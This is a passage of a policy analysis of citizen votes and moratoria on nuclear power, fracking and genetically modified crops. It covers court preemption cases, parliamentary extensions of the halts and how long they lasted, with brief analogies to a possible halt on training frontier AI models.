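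Opponents warned of blackouts and higher bills. After months of studying the measure and possible alternatives, the legislature passed three milder laws just before the vote, and Governor Jerry Brown signed them within days of the election. The most important barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel, and the third required a study of building reactors underground. None shut down existing plants.

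The laws gave cautious voters a reason to reject the measure, much as the Energy Act later did in Switzerland. An Assembly committee titled its main report on the subject an analysis of "Proposition 15 and its alternatives", which suggests that the threat of the vote at least set the timing of the laws. The legislature might have acted without that threat, since worries about waste were growing.

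The Energy Commission found in 1978 that no approved means of permanent disposal existed. San Diego Gas & Electric abandoned its planned Sundesert plant the same year. Two other utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued, arguing that federal law displaced the state's because Congress had given the federal government control of nuclear safety.

The Supreme Court ruled for California in April 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Its reasoning went as follows:

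- Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state can't halt construction because it considers reactors unsafe.
- States keep their traditional power to decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense.
- Unsolved waste disposal is an economic problem as well as a safety problem. If spent fuel has nowhere to go, storage fills up and a plant may have to shut down, which makes its costs unpredictable.
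- California said that its purpose was economic, and the committee's report supported this. The justices declined to search for a hidden safety motive.

The utilities had some reason to be suspicious, since safety had dominated the debate over Proposition 15. But the many legislators who pass a law don't share a single motive, and the justices pointed out that a state could block a plant on economic grounds anyway.

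Proposition 15 would have been much harder to defend in court, because it made the state legislature judge whether reactor safety systems worked. Its supporters may therefore have gotten a more durable halt than if they had won. But the laws exempted the Diablo Canyon plant because it was already under construction. It opened in the 1980s, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep it running until 2030.

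The halt was still in force in 2026, fifty years after Brown signed it. Legislators have introduced bills to exempt small reactors, but the original condition remains unmet because the United States has no permanent repository for high-level waste. A halt that ends only when a condition is met can last far longer than a ten-year halt if the people who want to build have no control over the condition.

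### When trying again helped

In almost every series, the narrower proposal did better. The ten-year halt won more support than the phase-out in 1990 and again in 2003, when both lost. Restrictions on animal experiments did better than abolition, and in Maine a five-year transition did slightly better than an immediate ban. In November 1976, voters in Montana and Oregon rejected strict nuclear measures resembling Proposition 15. Campaigners returned with narrower proposals that required voters' approval of any new plant, among other conditions. These passed in Montana in 1978 with about 65% of the vote and in Oregon in 1980 with 53%.

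Montana voted before Three Mile Island, so an accident isn't always necessary, and two votes in Maine showed that an accident isn't enough either. Accidents seem to matter most when a proposal already has substantial support and the plants haven't been built. They can also change policy without a vote. The Swiss government dropped its plans for new reactors within weeks of Fukushima, more than five years before the Greens' initiative reached the ballot.

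Campaigners can prepare for such an event even though they can't predict it. The Basel group already had a moratorium in mind before Chernobyl, so it could move quickly once other opponents were willing to join. Timing would matter even more for AI. A Swiss initiative launched after a serious AI accident could easily take four years to reach voters. By then the systems involved would be out of date, and public alarm might have faded. A Californian measure could reach voters much sooner if someone could pay for gathering the signatures.

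Defeats changed policy mainly because officials were willing to compromise. Their compromises produced the Swiss licensing law of 1979, the tighter rules on animal experiments, the 2017 ban and California's halt. In each case, the campaign looked strong enough to worry officials, and they could offer a milder version of what campaigners wanted. The 2022 initiative on animal experiments had almost no support in parliament and was too extreme to bargain over, so officials opposed it without offering an alternative.

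A reasonable compromise from parliament draws away the moderate voters that campaigners need to win. It also leaves campaigners dependent on the officials who offered it. The Swiss parliament, for example, banned new nuclear plants as a concession to one initiative, then voted nine years later to allow them again as a concession to another.

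## How courts and higher governments cancel local votes

In November 2012, about 60% of voters in Longmont, Colorado, voted to ban fracking in the city. The state's supreme court struck down the ban in May 2016. The judges considered only whether a city could forbid something that the state regulated and allowed, not whether fracking was dangerous.

Such cases turn on preemption, which takes three forms:

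- *Express preemption*: legislators write into the higher law that lower governments may not regulate the subject.
- *Field preemption*: the higher law has no such clause, but it covers the subject so fully that judges conclude legislators wanted to leave no room for local rules.
- *Conflict preemption*: the local rule clashes with the higher law. In the plainest case nobody can obey both, because one requires what the other forbids. Many courts also strike down local rules that merely obstruct the purpose of the higher law.

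Local voters have no more power over these subjects than their city or county has. Preemption undid all five of the following votes.

| Vote | Yes | Form of preemption | Who canceled it | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longmont, Colorado, 2012: fracking ban | About 60% | Conflict with state law | Colorado Supreme Court, 2016 | About 42 months |
| Fort Collins, Colorado, 2013: five-year halt to fracking | About 55% | Conflict with state law | Trial court, 2014; Colorado Supreme Court, 2016 | At least 9 months |
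| Denton, Texas, 2014: fracking ban | 58.6% | Express, in a new state law | Texas legislature, 2015 | About 6 months, never enforced |
| Maui County, Hawaii, 2014: halt to modified crops | 50.2% | Express (federal law) and field (state law) | Federal courts, 2015 and 2016 | None |
| Monterey County, California, 2016: limits on oil drilling | 56% | Conflict with state law | California Supreme Court, 2023 | None, for the parts struck down |

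How long a measure stayed in force depended partly on local officials. Longmont's city government defended its ban, and the trial judge suspended the ruling against the ban during the appeal. In Maui and Monterey, county officials agreed to put the measures on hold before the measures took effect.

### A ban and a five-year pause in Colorado

Colorado's constitution gives cities with their own charters final authority over purely local matters. In *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), the Colorado Supreme Court therefore first had to decide whether fracking was a purely local matter.

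The judges noted that pools of oil and gas extend beyond city limits, so a ban in Longmont could waste fuel and reduce the income of owners outside the city. They also worried about a "ripple effect", in which other cities would copy Longmont until fracking was effectively banned statewide. But cities had long controlled land use. They concluded that the state and the city both had an interest, so the ban could stand only if it did not conflict with state law.

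Nothing in state law expressly stopped cities from regulating fracking. The judges also rejected field preemption, because legislators had acknowledged that cities could regulate land used for drilling. But the court found that Longmont's ban conflicted with state law, because a company could follow all the state's rules and still be unable to frack there. State law was meant to let each oil and gas pool produce up to its "maximum efficient rate", consistent with protecting health and the environment, and a state commission had written detailed rules on everything from chemical disclosure to waste pits.

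Companies could obey both the local ban and state law, since state law did not require anyone to frack. But the judges applied the broader test, under which a local rule fails if it "materially impedes" a state interest. It is hard for any ban to pass this test where the state already licenses the activity.

The ban's supporters wanted a trial on disputed facts, including whether companies could frack safely in Longmont. The judges said these facts would make no difference, because preemption depends on comparing the city's rules with the state's, and they struck down the ban without a trial.

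Fort Collins hoped that a moratorium would do better. Its voters had halted fracking for five years to study the effects on health and property values, and the city called this a temporary "time-out". In the Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n* (2016), decided the same day, the judges gave two main reasons for disagreeing:

- Five years was too long. An earlier Colorado case had involved a ten-month halt to new development in a gambling district, and the judges considered five years "different in kind".
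- A moratorium is supposed to preserve the status quo while officials study a problem. Companies were already fracking virtually all of Colorado's oil and gas wells, so this one disrupted the status quo.

The judges said they were not deciding whether a much shorter moratorium would be lawful. Their reasoning suggests that courts are more likely to uphold a local pause if it lasts months and starts before the technology is in general use. This is a problem for campaigners, because voters have the least reason to worry about a technology at that stage.

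Longmont's council had also adopted milder rules, which kept most new drilling sites out of residential areas and required companies to tell emergency crews which chemicals they used. The state sued over those rules too, but it and the industry dropped the case in October 2014 and agreed never to challenge the rules again, according to the City of Longmont's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont’s Fracking Restrictions*. The state did so as part of a deal with Jared Polis, a wealthy congressman, who in return withdrew his support for two statewide initiatives against drilling. The initiatives never reached a vote, but the deal gave Longmont more lasting protection than the ban its own voters had passed.

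### Denton and the Texas legislature

Denton, a city north of Dallas with more than 270 gas wells, voted in November 2014 to ban fracking. Campaigners needed 596 signatures and collected about 1,871. The state's land office and an oil industry association sued within twelve hours of the result, according to Ballotpedia's *City of Denton Fracking Ban Initiative (November 2014)*.

No court ruled on the ban, because the Texas Legislature acted first. Its *H.B. No. 40* expressly preempts local control of oil and gas operations by giving the state "exclusive jurisdiction" over them and forbidding cities to ban or limit them. Cities may still regulate activity above ground, such as traffic, noise and lights, and can require a reasonable distance between wells and homes. But their rules must be commercially reasonable and must not effectively prohibit drilling.

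The House passed the bill by 125 votes to 20 and the Senate by 24 to 7. These margins were large enough for it to take effect as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed it, on May 18, 2015. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the bill was the most prominent of many lawmakers filed in response to Denton's vote.

The legislators also declared that existing state law already occupied the field, making Denton's ban unlawful from the start. They may have been less sure than they sounded. Before the bill passed, Terrence Welch, a lawyer who had helped write several Texas cities' drilling rules, thought the lawsuits could go either way. The bill removed that uncertainty by preempting such bans expressly.

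Denton's council then had to choose between repealing the ban and almost certainly losing in court. In June, the council voted 7 to 1 to repeal it. By then a gas company, Vantage Energy, had resumed fracking in the city, according to the Texas Tribune. This suggests the ban had held back some work even though the city never enforced it.

The vote also led to other places losing powers. *H.B. No. 40* applies to every city in Texas, including those that had never considered a ban. Oklahoma passed a similar law the same spring, as the Oil & Gas Journal reported. Campaigners who start with one sympathetic town therefore put the powers of other towns at risk. Congress can similarly limit the powers of states, including their power to regulate AI.

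### How and where in Monterey County

Monterey County's Measure Z banned fracking, drilling new wells, and injecting wastewater from oil production underground or storing it in ponds. Oil companies sued two days before it was due to take effect.

*Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023) depended on the difference between how companies produce oil and where they produce it. A 1961 state law directed California's oil and gas supervisor to let operators use all production methods the supervisor considered suitable. The California Supreme Court held that Measure Z took this decision away from the supervisor by banning some methods throughout the county.

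The measure's sponsors, Protect Monterey County, replied that it regulated land use. They relied on a 2006 case in which the same court had let Santa Cruz County restrict logging to certain zones, although only the state could regulate how loggers worked. The judges took two parts of Measure Z as signs that it regulated methods, even though a ban on all new wells could be read as a rule about location. The measure defined wells broadly enough to include those that companies drill to inject steam into existing fields, and it described new drilling as a "risky oil operation".

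The sponsors also argued that companies could obey both laws by giving up the banned methods or by not producing oil at all. The judges answered that, by this reasoning, no local ban could conflict with state law, because people can nearly always comply with a ban by doing nothing.

The ban on fracking survived because the trial judge dismissed that part of the case, since none of the companies that sued were fracking in the county or planning to. The ban therefore did not stop any existing or planned fracking, and voters lost the parts of the measure that, by the trial judge's estimate, would have ended local oil production within five years.

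The judges said they were not deciding whether a county could ban drilling through proper zoning. But companies soon tried to apply the ruling more widely. Greif, in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. et al. v. County of Monterey et al*, describes how they cited it against Los Angeles' plan to phase out drilling. Others argued that cities could no longer even attach conditions to a drilling permit. Greif warned that the threat of expensive lawsuits could stop local governments from using powers they still had.

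### When lawmakers give power back

A defeat in court can still lead to a change in the law. Members of Protect Monterey County took their complaint to the state legislature, where their accounts inspired a bill by Assemblymember Dawn Addis, according to Monterey County Now (2024). Governor Newsom signed the bill, AB 3233, in September 2024, eight years after the vote, and it took effect in January 2025. It confirms that local governments may regulate or prohibit oil and gas operations (Legal Planet, *New Law Reaffirms Local Authority to Ban Oil Drilling*, 2024).

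After the 2016 rulings, Colorado campaigners turned to a statewide initiative, which a state law could not preempt in the same way. Proposition 112, on the ballot in November 2018, would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and water sources. State regulators estimated that this would put about 85% of nonfederal land off limits. The industry spent roughly $40 million against the measure, many times what supporters had. The measure lost with about 45% of the vote.

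In the same election, Colorado voters chose Polis as governor and gave his party control of both houses of the legislature. In April 2019 he signed Senate Bill 181, which changed the state commission's job from fostering oil and gas production to regulating it. The law also let cities and counties set stricter rules than the state's and decide where companies could drill. But it required local rules to be necessary and reasonable, so it did not clearly allow a complete ban like Longmont's.

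Supporters of Proposition 112 got part of what they wanted five months after losing. The election of a sympathetic governor and legislature probably mattered more than the initiative, which won only 45% of the vote. In both states, the higher government that had blocked local votes changed its position for political reasons, and no court had to overturn its own ruling.

### Maui's modified crops

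Maui County was a center for developing genetically modified seeds because its climate lets companies grow crops all year. Monsanto and Dow AgroSciences ran much of this work. AgWeb's *Maui Votes to Ban GMOs* reported that when residents proposed a moratorium in 2014, Monsanto spent $5.1 million opposing it and Dow AgroSciences spent nearly $1.8 million.

Opponents spent nearly $8 million, or about $360 for each no vote. That was more than 87 times as much as supporters spent, according to Civil Beat (2014). The moratorium still passed, by 23,082 votes to 22,005, as Agri-Pulse (2014) reported from state figures.

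The companies sued nine days after the vote, and within days the county agreed to an injunction, a court order not to apply the measure. The mayor and council had opposed the measure during the campaign, so its sponsors had to defend it themselves. The companies argued that the sponsors had no right to do so. In 2013 the US Supreme Court had ruled that sponsoring an initiative does not by itself entitle someone to defend it in federal court.

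Maui's sponsors overcame this objection because some of them had a personal stake. Two were organic farmers who said pollen and pesticides from the seed companies' fields threatened their business. Campaigners who expect officials to abandon their measure would benefit from including sponsors who have a personal stake.

A federal trial judge ruled against the moratorium in June 2015. *Federal Court Says Maui County GMO Ban Unenforceable* reports that the judge stressed she was not deciding whether modified crops were good or bad. She found that federal and state law both preempted the moratorium, and that its fines of up to $50,000 per violation far exceeded the $1,000 allowed by the county's charter. The sponsors could have avoided the problem with the fines by keeping them within the charter's limit.

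In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the Ninth Circuit also ruled against the moratorium, but on narrower grounds. It divided modified crops into two groups.

The first group was experimental crops that the US Department of Agriculture still regulated as possible plant pests. Congress had expressly barred states and counties from adding their own controls on moving such plants between states. The judges counted open-air field tests as movement, since wind can carry seeds away. They therefore ruled that federal law expressly preempted the local measure for these crops, which protected most of the research that made Maui important to the companies.

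The second group was crops that federal officials had already cleared for commercial growing. The appeals judges disagreed with the trial judge about these crops and held that federal law left states and counties free to ban them. More than 90% of American corn, soybeans and cotton came from modified varieties, and the judges did not believe Congress had meant to put so much farming beyond local control.

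Hawaii's own laws then ended the moratorium. None of the state's five chapters of law on seeds, weeds, plant imports and invasive species mentioned modified crops, but its agriculture department could restrict any plant it considered harmful. The judges concluded that legislators wanted this system to be the only one, a ground for overriding local law known as field preemption.

That conclusion is open to question. The department had written no rules on the spread of modified genes to other crops, so the ruling left the sponsors' main worry unregulated. The judges were right that the department had the power to act, but they had to infer from general laws on harmful plants that counties could not act in the meantime.

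The county had called its measure a moratorium, but the judges said it was more accurately a ban. It had no end date, and the council could have changed or lifted it only by a two-thirds vote, after a safety study and a public hearing.

### Why two other counties kept their bans

Mendocino County, in northern California, became the first American county to ban genetically modified crops in March 2004, with about 57% of the vote. Jackson County, Oregon, passed a similar ban in May 2014 with 66%. Both bans survived, mainly because state law allowed them.

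Judges had not read California's plant laws as barring counties from making their own rules. A bill to preempt local rules, backed by the seed industry, failed in 2006. A 2014 law required counties to get the state's consent before regulating seeds, but it expressly kept existing local rules enforceable. There was also little to fight over in Mendocino, since its main crops included wine grapes and pears and hardly anyone there grew genetically modified plants.

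Oregon offers a better test, because two neighboring counties voted on similar bans on the same day. In October 2013 the legislature had barred local governments from regulating seeds, but it exempted Jackson County, where campaigners had already qualified their measure for the ballot. Josephine County got no exemption, but 58% of its voters approved a ban.

A state judge struck down the Josephine ban in 2016 because of the 2013 law. In Jackson County, farmers who grew modified alfalfa challenged the ban in federal court under a different law, which protects ordinary farming practices from local restrictions. The judge upheld the ban in 2015, noting that legislators had known about the measure when they exempted the county from the 2013 law. A settlement later that year gave the farmers up to eight years to phase out the alfalfa they had already planted.

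The two counties had similar farms and worries, and both measures won easily. Jackson County kept its ban because its campaigners got the measure on the ballot before the legislature acted.

### Which votes survive

A local vote usually stands if the voters already have legal power over what they are voting on. Zoning authority gives them some of that power, and owning the plant gives them more.

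Sacramento's June 1989 vote to close the Rancho Seco reactor is the clearest example of a local vote that was hard to overturn in court. Under the 1983 Supreme Court ruling on California's nuclear laws, a city that tried to shut a private company's reactor on safety grounds would almost certainly have lost. But Sacramento's voters elected the board of the utility that owned Rancho Seco. A federal license allows an owner to run a reactor but does not require the owner to do so, so the board could close the plant just as a private owner could. Nobody else had a strong claim for lost property, since the losses fell on the utility's own customers.

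Fort Collins is an exception. Colorado's judges overturned the city's vote even though they agreed, as state legislators had, that cities had power over land used for drilling. New York's highest court reached the opposite result in 2014, when it let the towns of Dryden and Middlefield use zoning to keep out oil and gas companies. Town boards, not voters, had passed those bans. Although a New York law expressly displaced local regulation of the industry, the judges read it as covering only how companies drill, which left towns to decide where drilling could happen.

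A local ban is therefore more likely to survive if it rests on the town's power over land. Even then, it may fail if the state has a policy of promoting the activity, as Colorado did with drilling. State judges differ on how much a town may obstruct such a policy. Denton's voters took a greater risk because their ordinance expressly stated it was not a land-use regulation. They may have had little choice, since Texas courts generally don't let voters change zoning by initiative.

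A vote based on ownership is safer from being cancelled because the voters are giving up their own project, not forbidding someone else's. But ownership also limits what they can stop. Sacramento's voters could close Rancho Seco but not Diablo Canyon, which belonged to a private company.

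## How long moratoria lasted and what they stopped

The Swiss moratorium on growing genetically modified crops was due to end on 27 November 2010. Parliament has extended it five times, and no Swiss farmer has grown a modified crop commercially. But nobody had applied to grow one before the vote either, so it is unclear whether the moratorium has stopped anything.

### What the Swiss moratorium covered

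The sponsors gathered 120,824 valid signatures in under eight months of 2003, and 55.7% of voters approved their proposal in November 2005. It required Swiss farming to stay free of genetic engineering for five years. It banned importing or selling modified seeds and plants intended for fields, gardens or forests, and modified animals intended for producing food. The animal ban changed little because Swiss law already kept modified vertebrates out of farming, so it newly affected only invertebrates such as honeybees and mussels.

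The initiative introduced its two bans with "in particular", so officials could have read it as also covering animal feed, fertilizer and veterinary drugs. The Bundesrat, the Swiss government, chose the narrow reading, which left these products out, in its message to parliament, *Botschaft über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2004). By then 55% of the world's soybeans came from modified seed. A feed ban would have raised Swiss farmers' costs while shops went on selling imported food made with the same soybeans.

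Each time Parliament has extended the moratorium, it has kept the exemptions for laboratories, greenhouses, field trials, food, feed, medicines and fertilizers. Agroscope, the federal farm research institute, has run a protected trial site in Zurich since 2014. By 2021 officials had approved eight trials there, with wheat, barley, potatoes, apples and maize, according to the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021).

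Researchers have paid heavily to use the exemption, though. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2011) found that in Swiss field trials of modified wheat, regulation and public opposition added about €1.26, most of it for security, to every euro spent on the research. Campaigners also still object to individual trials. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2026), an alliance against genetic engineering, called a proposed potato trial expensive and useless to Switzerland because the variety is used mainly for french fries.

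The Swiss moratorium stopped only the commercial growing of genetically modified crops and let research continue. A halt on training frontier AI models would do roughly the opposite, since it would stop development and leave existing models in use. The Swiss research exemptions gave scientists less reason to fight each extension, but AI researchers would have no similar exemption.

### Five extensions

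The government opposed the initiative in 2004, arguing that the existing permit system was strict enough and that a moratorium would discriminate against one technology, hurt Switzerland's reputation for research and invite trade disputes. Parliament also recommended a no vote. By July 2009 the government itself was proposing to extend the moratorium, according to a timeline by BAFU, the federal environment office.

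| New end date | Parliament's decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2010 | Wait for a national research program on risks and benefits |
| November 2017 | 2013 | Public opposition, and the value of a GM-free reputation |
| December 2021 | 2017 | The same, with doubts about keeping modified and ordinary crops apart |
| December 2025 | 2022 | Time to decide how to treat gene editing, and to see what the EU does |
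| December 2030 | 2025 | Avoid a legal gap before a law on new breeding methods is ready |

Geiser explained in *GMO moratorium extended for three years* that the first extension was meant to allow time for a national program to finish studying modified plants, with a final report due by 2012. The researchers found no evidence that the plants harmed health or the environment, but they expected the varieties then available to bring Swiss farmers little benefit. Parliament still extended the moratorium again in 2013, giving different reasons.

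In 2016 the government tried to prepare for an end to the moratorium by proposing special zones for growing modified crops and detailed rules for keeping them away from ordinary ones. Parliament clearly rejected both ideas and extended the moratorium for another four years. By 2017 it had also deleted its earlier instruction to the government to write such rules during the moratorium, although the sponsors of the 2005 initiative had said that a pause would give officials time to write the best possible protection for conventional farming.

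Gene editing then complicated the question, because methods such as CRISPR can make small, targeted changes in a plant's own genes without adding genes from another species. Inspectors often can't tell these plants from ones with ordinary mutations. The government decided that they still counted as genetically modified, and in 2021 it asked for four more years to work out how to regulate them. Of the 116 organizations and authorities that took a position, 80% supported an extension, including all 25 cantons that replied. Agroscope and the federal biosafety committee (SECB) opposed it. So politicians and farmers supported the moratorium more strongly than the government's own specialists did.

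For the latest extension, a parliamentary committee proposed two more years, to the end of 2027, because the government was late with its law on gene editing. The government, which had opposed a five-year halt in 2005, asked for five years instead. It feared that parliament might not finish the new law by the end of 2027, according to Saurer's *Gentech-Moratorium*. Saurer, writing for the business federation economiesuisse, accused the government of stalling. The lower house approved the five-year extension by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reported, and nobody in the upper house voted against it.

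### Why a temporary halt can become lasting

Switzerland's moratorium gave its supporters a political advantage once it was in place, even though it had an end date and would lapse if legislators did nothing. Before 2005, supporters had to persuade a majority to change the existing rules. Afterward, people who wanted to grow modified crops had to persuade a majority to accept zones, safety distances and liability rules. Until parliament agreed on those rules, letting the moratorium lapse looked like the risky change, so each delay in writing them became a reason to extend it again.

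Farmers and food companies also built a brand on the halt. The initiative's sponsors had wanted this from the start, since their main aim was to position Swiss farms as producers of GM-free food. By 2021, farm groups and food businesses were telling the government that the moratorium had helped them at home and in export markets because customers trusted Swiss products more. Some bakers, butchers and restaurant owners worried that they would lose sales if modified crops appeared in Swiss fields. (Part of that trust may come from a voluntary decision by the farm sector not to import modified feed, which would outlast the moratorium.)

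Legislators risk very little by renewing the moratorium. The government found in 2021 that it had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, and the seed companies that might object are a few large multinationals for which Switzerland is a small market. The latest bill in effect changed one date. The National Council's Science, Education and Culture Committee, which drafted it, skipped the usual public consultation because it already knew everyone's position (*Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums*, 2024). The United States and Canada complained that the previous extension was protectionist and broke world trade rules, but neither has brought a case.

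A change in the law's form also made the halt easier to extend. Voters had put the original five-year halt in the constitution, but in 2010 parliament moved it to an ordinary law, so extending it has since required only a parliamentary majority. Opponents could have forced a referendum on each extension with 50,000 signatures but never did. The ten-year halt to new nuclear plants, by contrast, expired in 2000.

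The most important of these conditions is probably an organized group that benefits from the halt. The moratorium gave Swiss farmers a product to sell, while the people who might gain from modified crops were mostly future buyers of varieties that did not yet exist.

### The law that is supposed to replace it

In 2022 parliament told the government to deliver a draft law on gene-edited plants by mid-2024, but the government postponed it to mid-2025 and then to early 2026. In April 2025 the government opened a consultation on a draft that separates conventional plants, plants from new breeding methods, and plants containing genes from other species. Only plants from new breeding methods would get a new approval system. The old gene technology law would still cover plants containing genes from other species.

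Both sides dislike the draft. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) rejects it because it would weaken risk assessment and limit consumers' choice. The industry association scienceindustries, in *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), objects that it is too strict for anyone to grow or import the new plants in practice. The federal biosafety committee (EFBS) also fears that the law would make nothing easier. Its doubts are more persuasive than the industry's because it has no commercial interest in the outcome.

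On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser EU rules for gene-edited plants. This increased the pressure on Switzerland because Swiss farmers depend heavily on seed bred in the EU. The Swiss law was still a draft at that point.

Opponents of looser rules had meanwhile started a popular initiative, the food-protection initiative. According to its signature sheet (Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative, 2025), it would have defined plants from new genomic techniques as genetically modified in the constitution. It would also have required labels, a risk assessment for every modified organism and restrictions on patents. The organizers handed it in on 27 February 2026 with the support of 137,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*. Le News' *Swiss anti-GM initiative gathers enough signatures for a vote* (2026) reported prematurely that this was enough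 for a vote.

Local officials had certified only about 98,000 of the signatures, and a recount found about 96,200 valid. The Federal Chancellery, which checks petitions, declared in June that the initiative had failed. The organizers said that replies from more than 240 municipalities proved that at least 5,000 more valid signatures existed. They filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, as Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* reported. If they are right about the 5,000, the initiative should have qualified. (A gap between the signatures a committee announces and those the Chancellery counts is not suspicious in itself. The 2026 referendum on new nuclear plants had one too, partly because its organizers wanted to spare officials work, according to Urech (2026), in *Gemeinden geschont*.)

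Without the initiative, the moratorium and what follows it depend on parliament. If the breeding law is not ready by 2030, a sixth extension is the most likely outcome.

### Austria's finished plant

Austria's parliament called a binding vote for 5 November 1978 on whether to start the country's first nuclear power plant, which had already been built at Zwentendorf, northwest of Vienna. The no side won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably led some conservatives who favored nuclear power to vote no. He stayed in office, and his party won a record majority six months later.

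Austrian voters had rejected only a law that would have let one plant, Zwentendorf, start operating, but in December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power altogether. The owners maintained the plant for years, hoping for a second vote. They gave up in 1985, when the plant had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion. The Chernobyl accident the following year ended most of the remaining support for nuclear power. In 1999 parliament added the ban to the constitution.

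This is the clearest case of a vote that stopped something, because the plant existed, its owners wanted to run it, and the government supported them.

### Sweden's phase-out

Sweden's parliament called an advisory vote on nuclear power for 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot ended in a phase-out. Six reactors were running, and the two more popular options differed mainly over another six that were finished or under construction. The option that narrowly won let all twelve operate. Sweden's nuclear output more than doubled over the next six years.

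Parliament then decided that the last reactor should close by 2010, a date that was not on the ballot. It dropped the deadline in 1997. The state forced the two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005, partly because Denmark had long objected to a nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mostly because the reactors were losing money. The other six still run and supply nearly a third of Sweden's electricity.

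In June 2010 Sweden's parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow new reactors as replacements for old ones. The freeze on new construction had lasted about thirty years, but only two of the twelve reactors had closed.

### Italy's two votes

Italians forced both of their nuclear referendums by collecting signatures. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, they voted to repeal three sets of rules. The first let the national government choose sites for nuclear plants when local authorities refused, the second provided payments to municipalities that hosted plants, and the third let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing a plant.

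Politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power anyway. The government announced a five-year moratorium on new plants, stopped construction at Montalto di Castro and had closed the three remaining plants by 1990. Caorso, the largest, had generated power for only about five years. The moratorium ended on schedule in the early 1990s, but nobody tried to build new plants for more than a decade.

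In 2009, Silvio Berlusconi's government introduced a law that allowed new nuclear plants again. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum to repeal it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plans and rewrote the law, apparently hoping to make the vote unnecessary. Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead on the new text, and 94% voted for repeal that June.

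Giorgia Meloni's government wants to bring back nuclear power. In October 2025 her cabinet approved a bill asking parliament for authority to write complete rules for new reactors. The government's energy plan includes a scenario in which nuclear plants supply about 11% of Italy's electricity by 2050. Ministers argue that voters rejected an older kind of reactor and that the small modular reactors they want are different.

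That argument is partly right, since the designs are new, but opponents in 2011 also objected to nuclear waste, which small reactors still produce. Italian law gives referendum results only limited protection. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down rules on local public services because parliament had brought them back only two months after voters repealed them. But the judges accepted that parliament may restore repealed rules once political or factual circumstances have changed, and after fourteen years and several elections, a government can easily say that they have.

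### Montana and Oregon

The initiatives that passed in Montana in 1978 and Oregon in 1980 required a statewide vote on any new nuclear plant. Oregon's also bars new plants until the federal government has licensed a permanent site for high-level waste, which it has not done.

Montana's voters had passed their initiative to keep the final say, but the legislature repealed it in 2021 without a public vote. An ordinary majority was enough, because Montana lets legislators amend or repeal initiative laws like any other law. The repeal's sponsors wanted small reactors as a possible replacement for the coal plant at Colstrip.

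Oregon's legislature has the same power over ordinary laws but has not used it in this case. Its members have proposed several exemptions for small reactors, but the original conditions were still in force in 2025.

### How long each halt lasted

| Vote | Who put it on the ballot | Years in force | How it ended, and who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana 1978 | Citizens | 1978–2021 (about 42 years) | Repeal by the legislature |
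| Austria 1978 | Parliament | 1978 to now (48 years) | Still in force, in the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden 1980 | Parliament (advisory) | 1980–2010 (about 30 years) | Parliament allowed new reactors |
| Oregon 1980 | Citizens | 1980 to at least 2025 (45 years) | In force in 2025 |
| Italy 1987 | Citizens | 1987–2009 (about 22 years) | New law under the Berlusconi government |
| Switzerland 2005 | Citizens | 2005 to now (21 years) | Runs to the end of 2030 after five extensions by parliament |
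| Italy 2011 | Citizens | From 2011 (at least 14 years) | Cabinet approved a bill for new reactors in 2025 |

Legislators lifted three of these halts, in Sweden, Italy and Montana, and voters ended none. The periods for Sweden and for Italy after 1987 are approximate, because those votes did not legally forbid new reactors and officials decided how to interpret them.

The list makes citizen votes look more durable than they are. It leaves out measures that courts canceled within months or years, as well as the Swiss nuclear halt, which ended as scheduled after ten years. Most of the halts on the list were also easy to keep. The Montana and Oregon laws lasted for decades in part because no utility was pressing to build a reactor there.

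### What would have happened without the votes

Nobody can observe what companies would have done without a halt, so evidence of what it stopped is indirect. The evidence comes from plans that existed before the vote, what happened in similar places without a halt, and what happened after a halt ended.

The evidence suggests that the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops had a small effect. In 2004 the government expected a five-year halt to delay development only slightly, because approval of any modified crop would take years anyway, and field trials and paperwork could continue in the meantime. No application to sell modified seed was pending in 2021, but this is weaker evidence, because companies have little reason to apply for a permit that officials are not allowed to grant.

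The neighboring countries are a better guide to what would have happened without Switzerland's 2005 vote. Austria, France, Germany and Italy had no general moratorium like Switzerland's, but they all banned the one modified maize that European farmers could otherwise grow, so their farmers grew no modified crops commercially. Without the vote, Swiss farmers would probably have grown none either, at least until gene editing arrived. The vote may have saved officials from refusing applications one at a time.

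Even a fully effective Swiss moratorium could not have slowed the technology much elsewhere. Farmers worldwide grow modified crops on more than 200 million hectares (Wüst 2026, *Neue Züchtungsverfahren (NZV) heute und morgen*). Switzerland has about 400,000 hectares of arable land, so planting modified crops on all of it would have raised the world total by about 0.2%.

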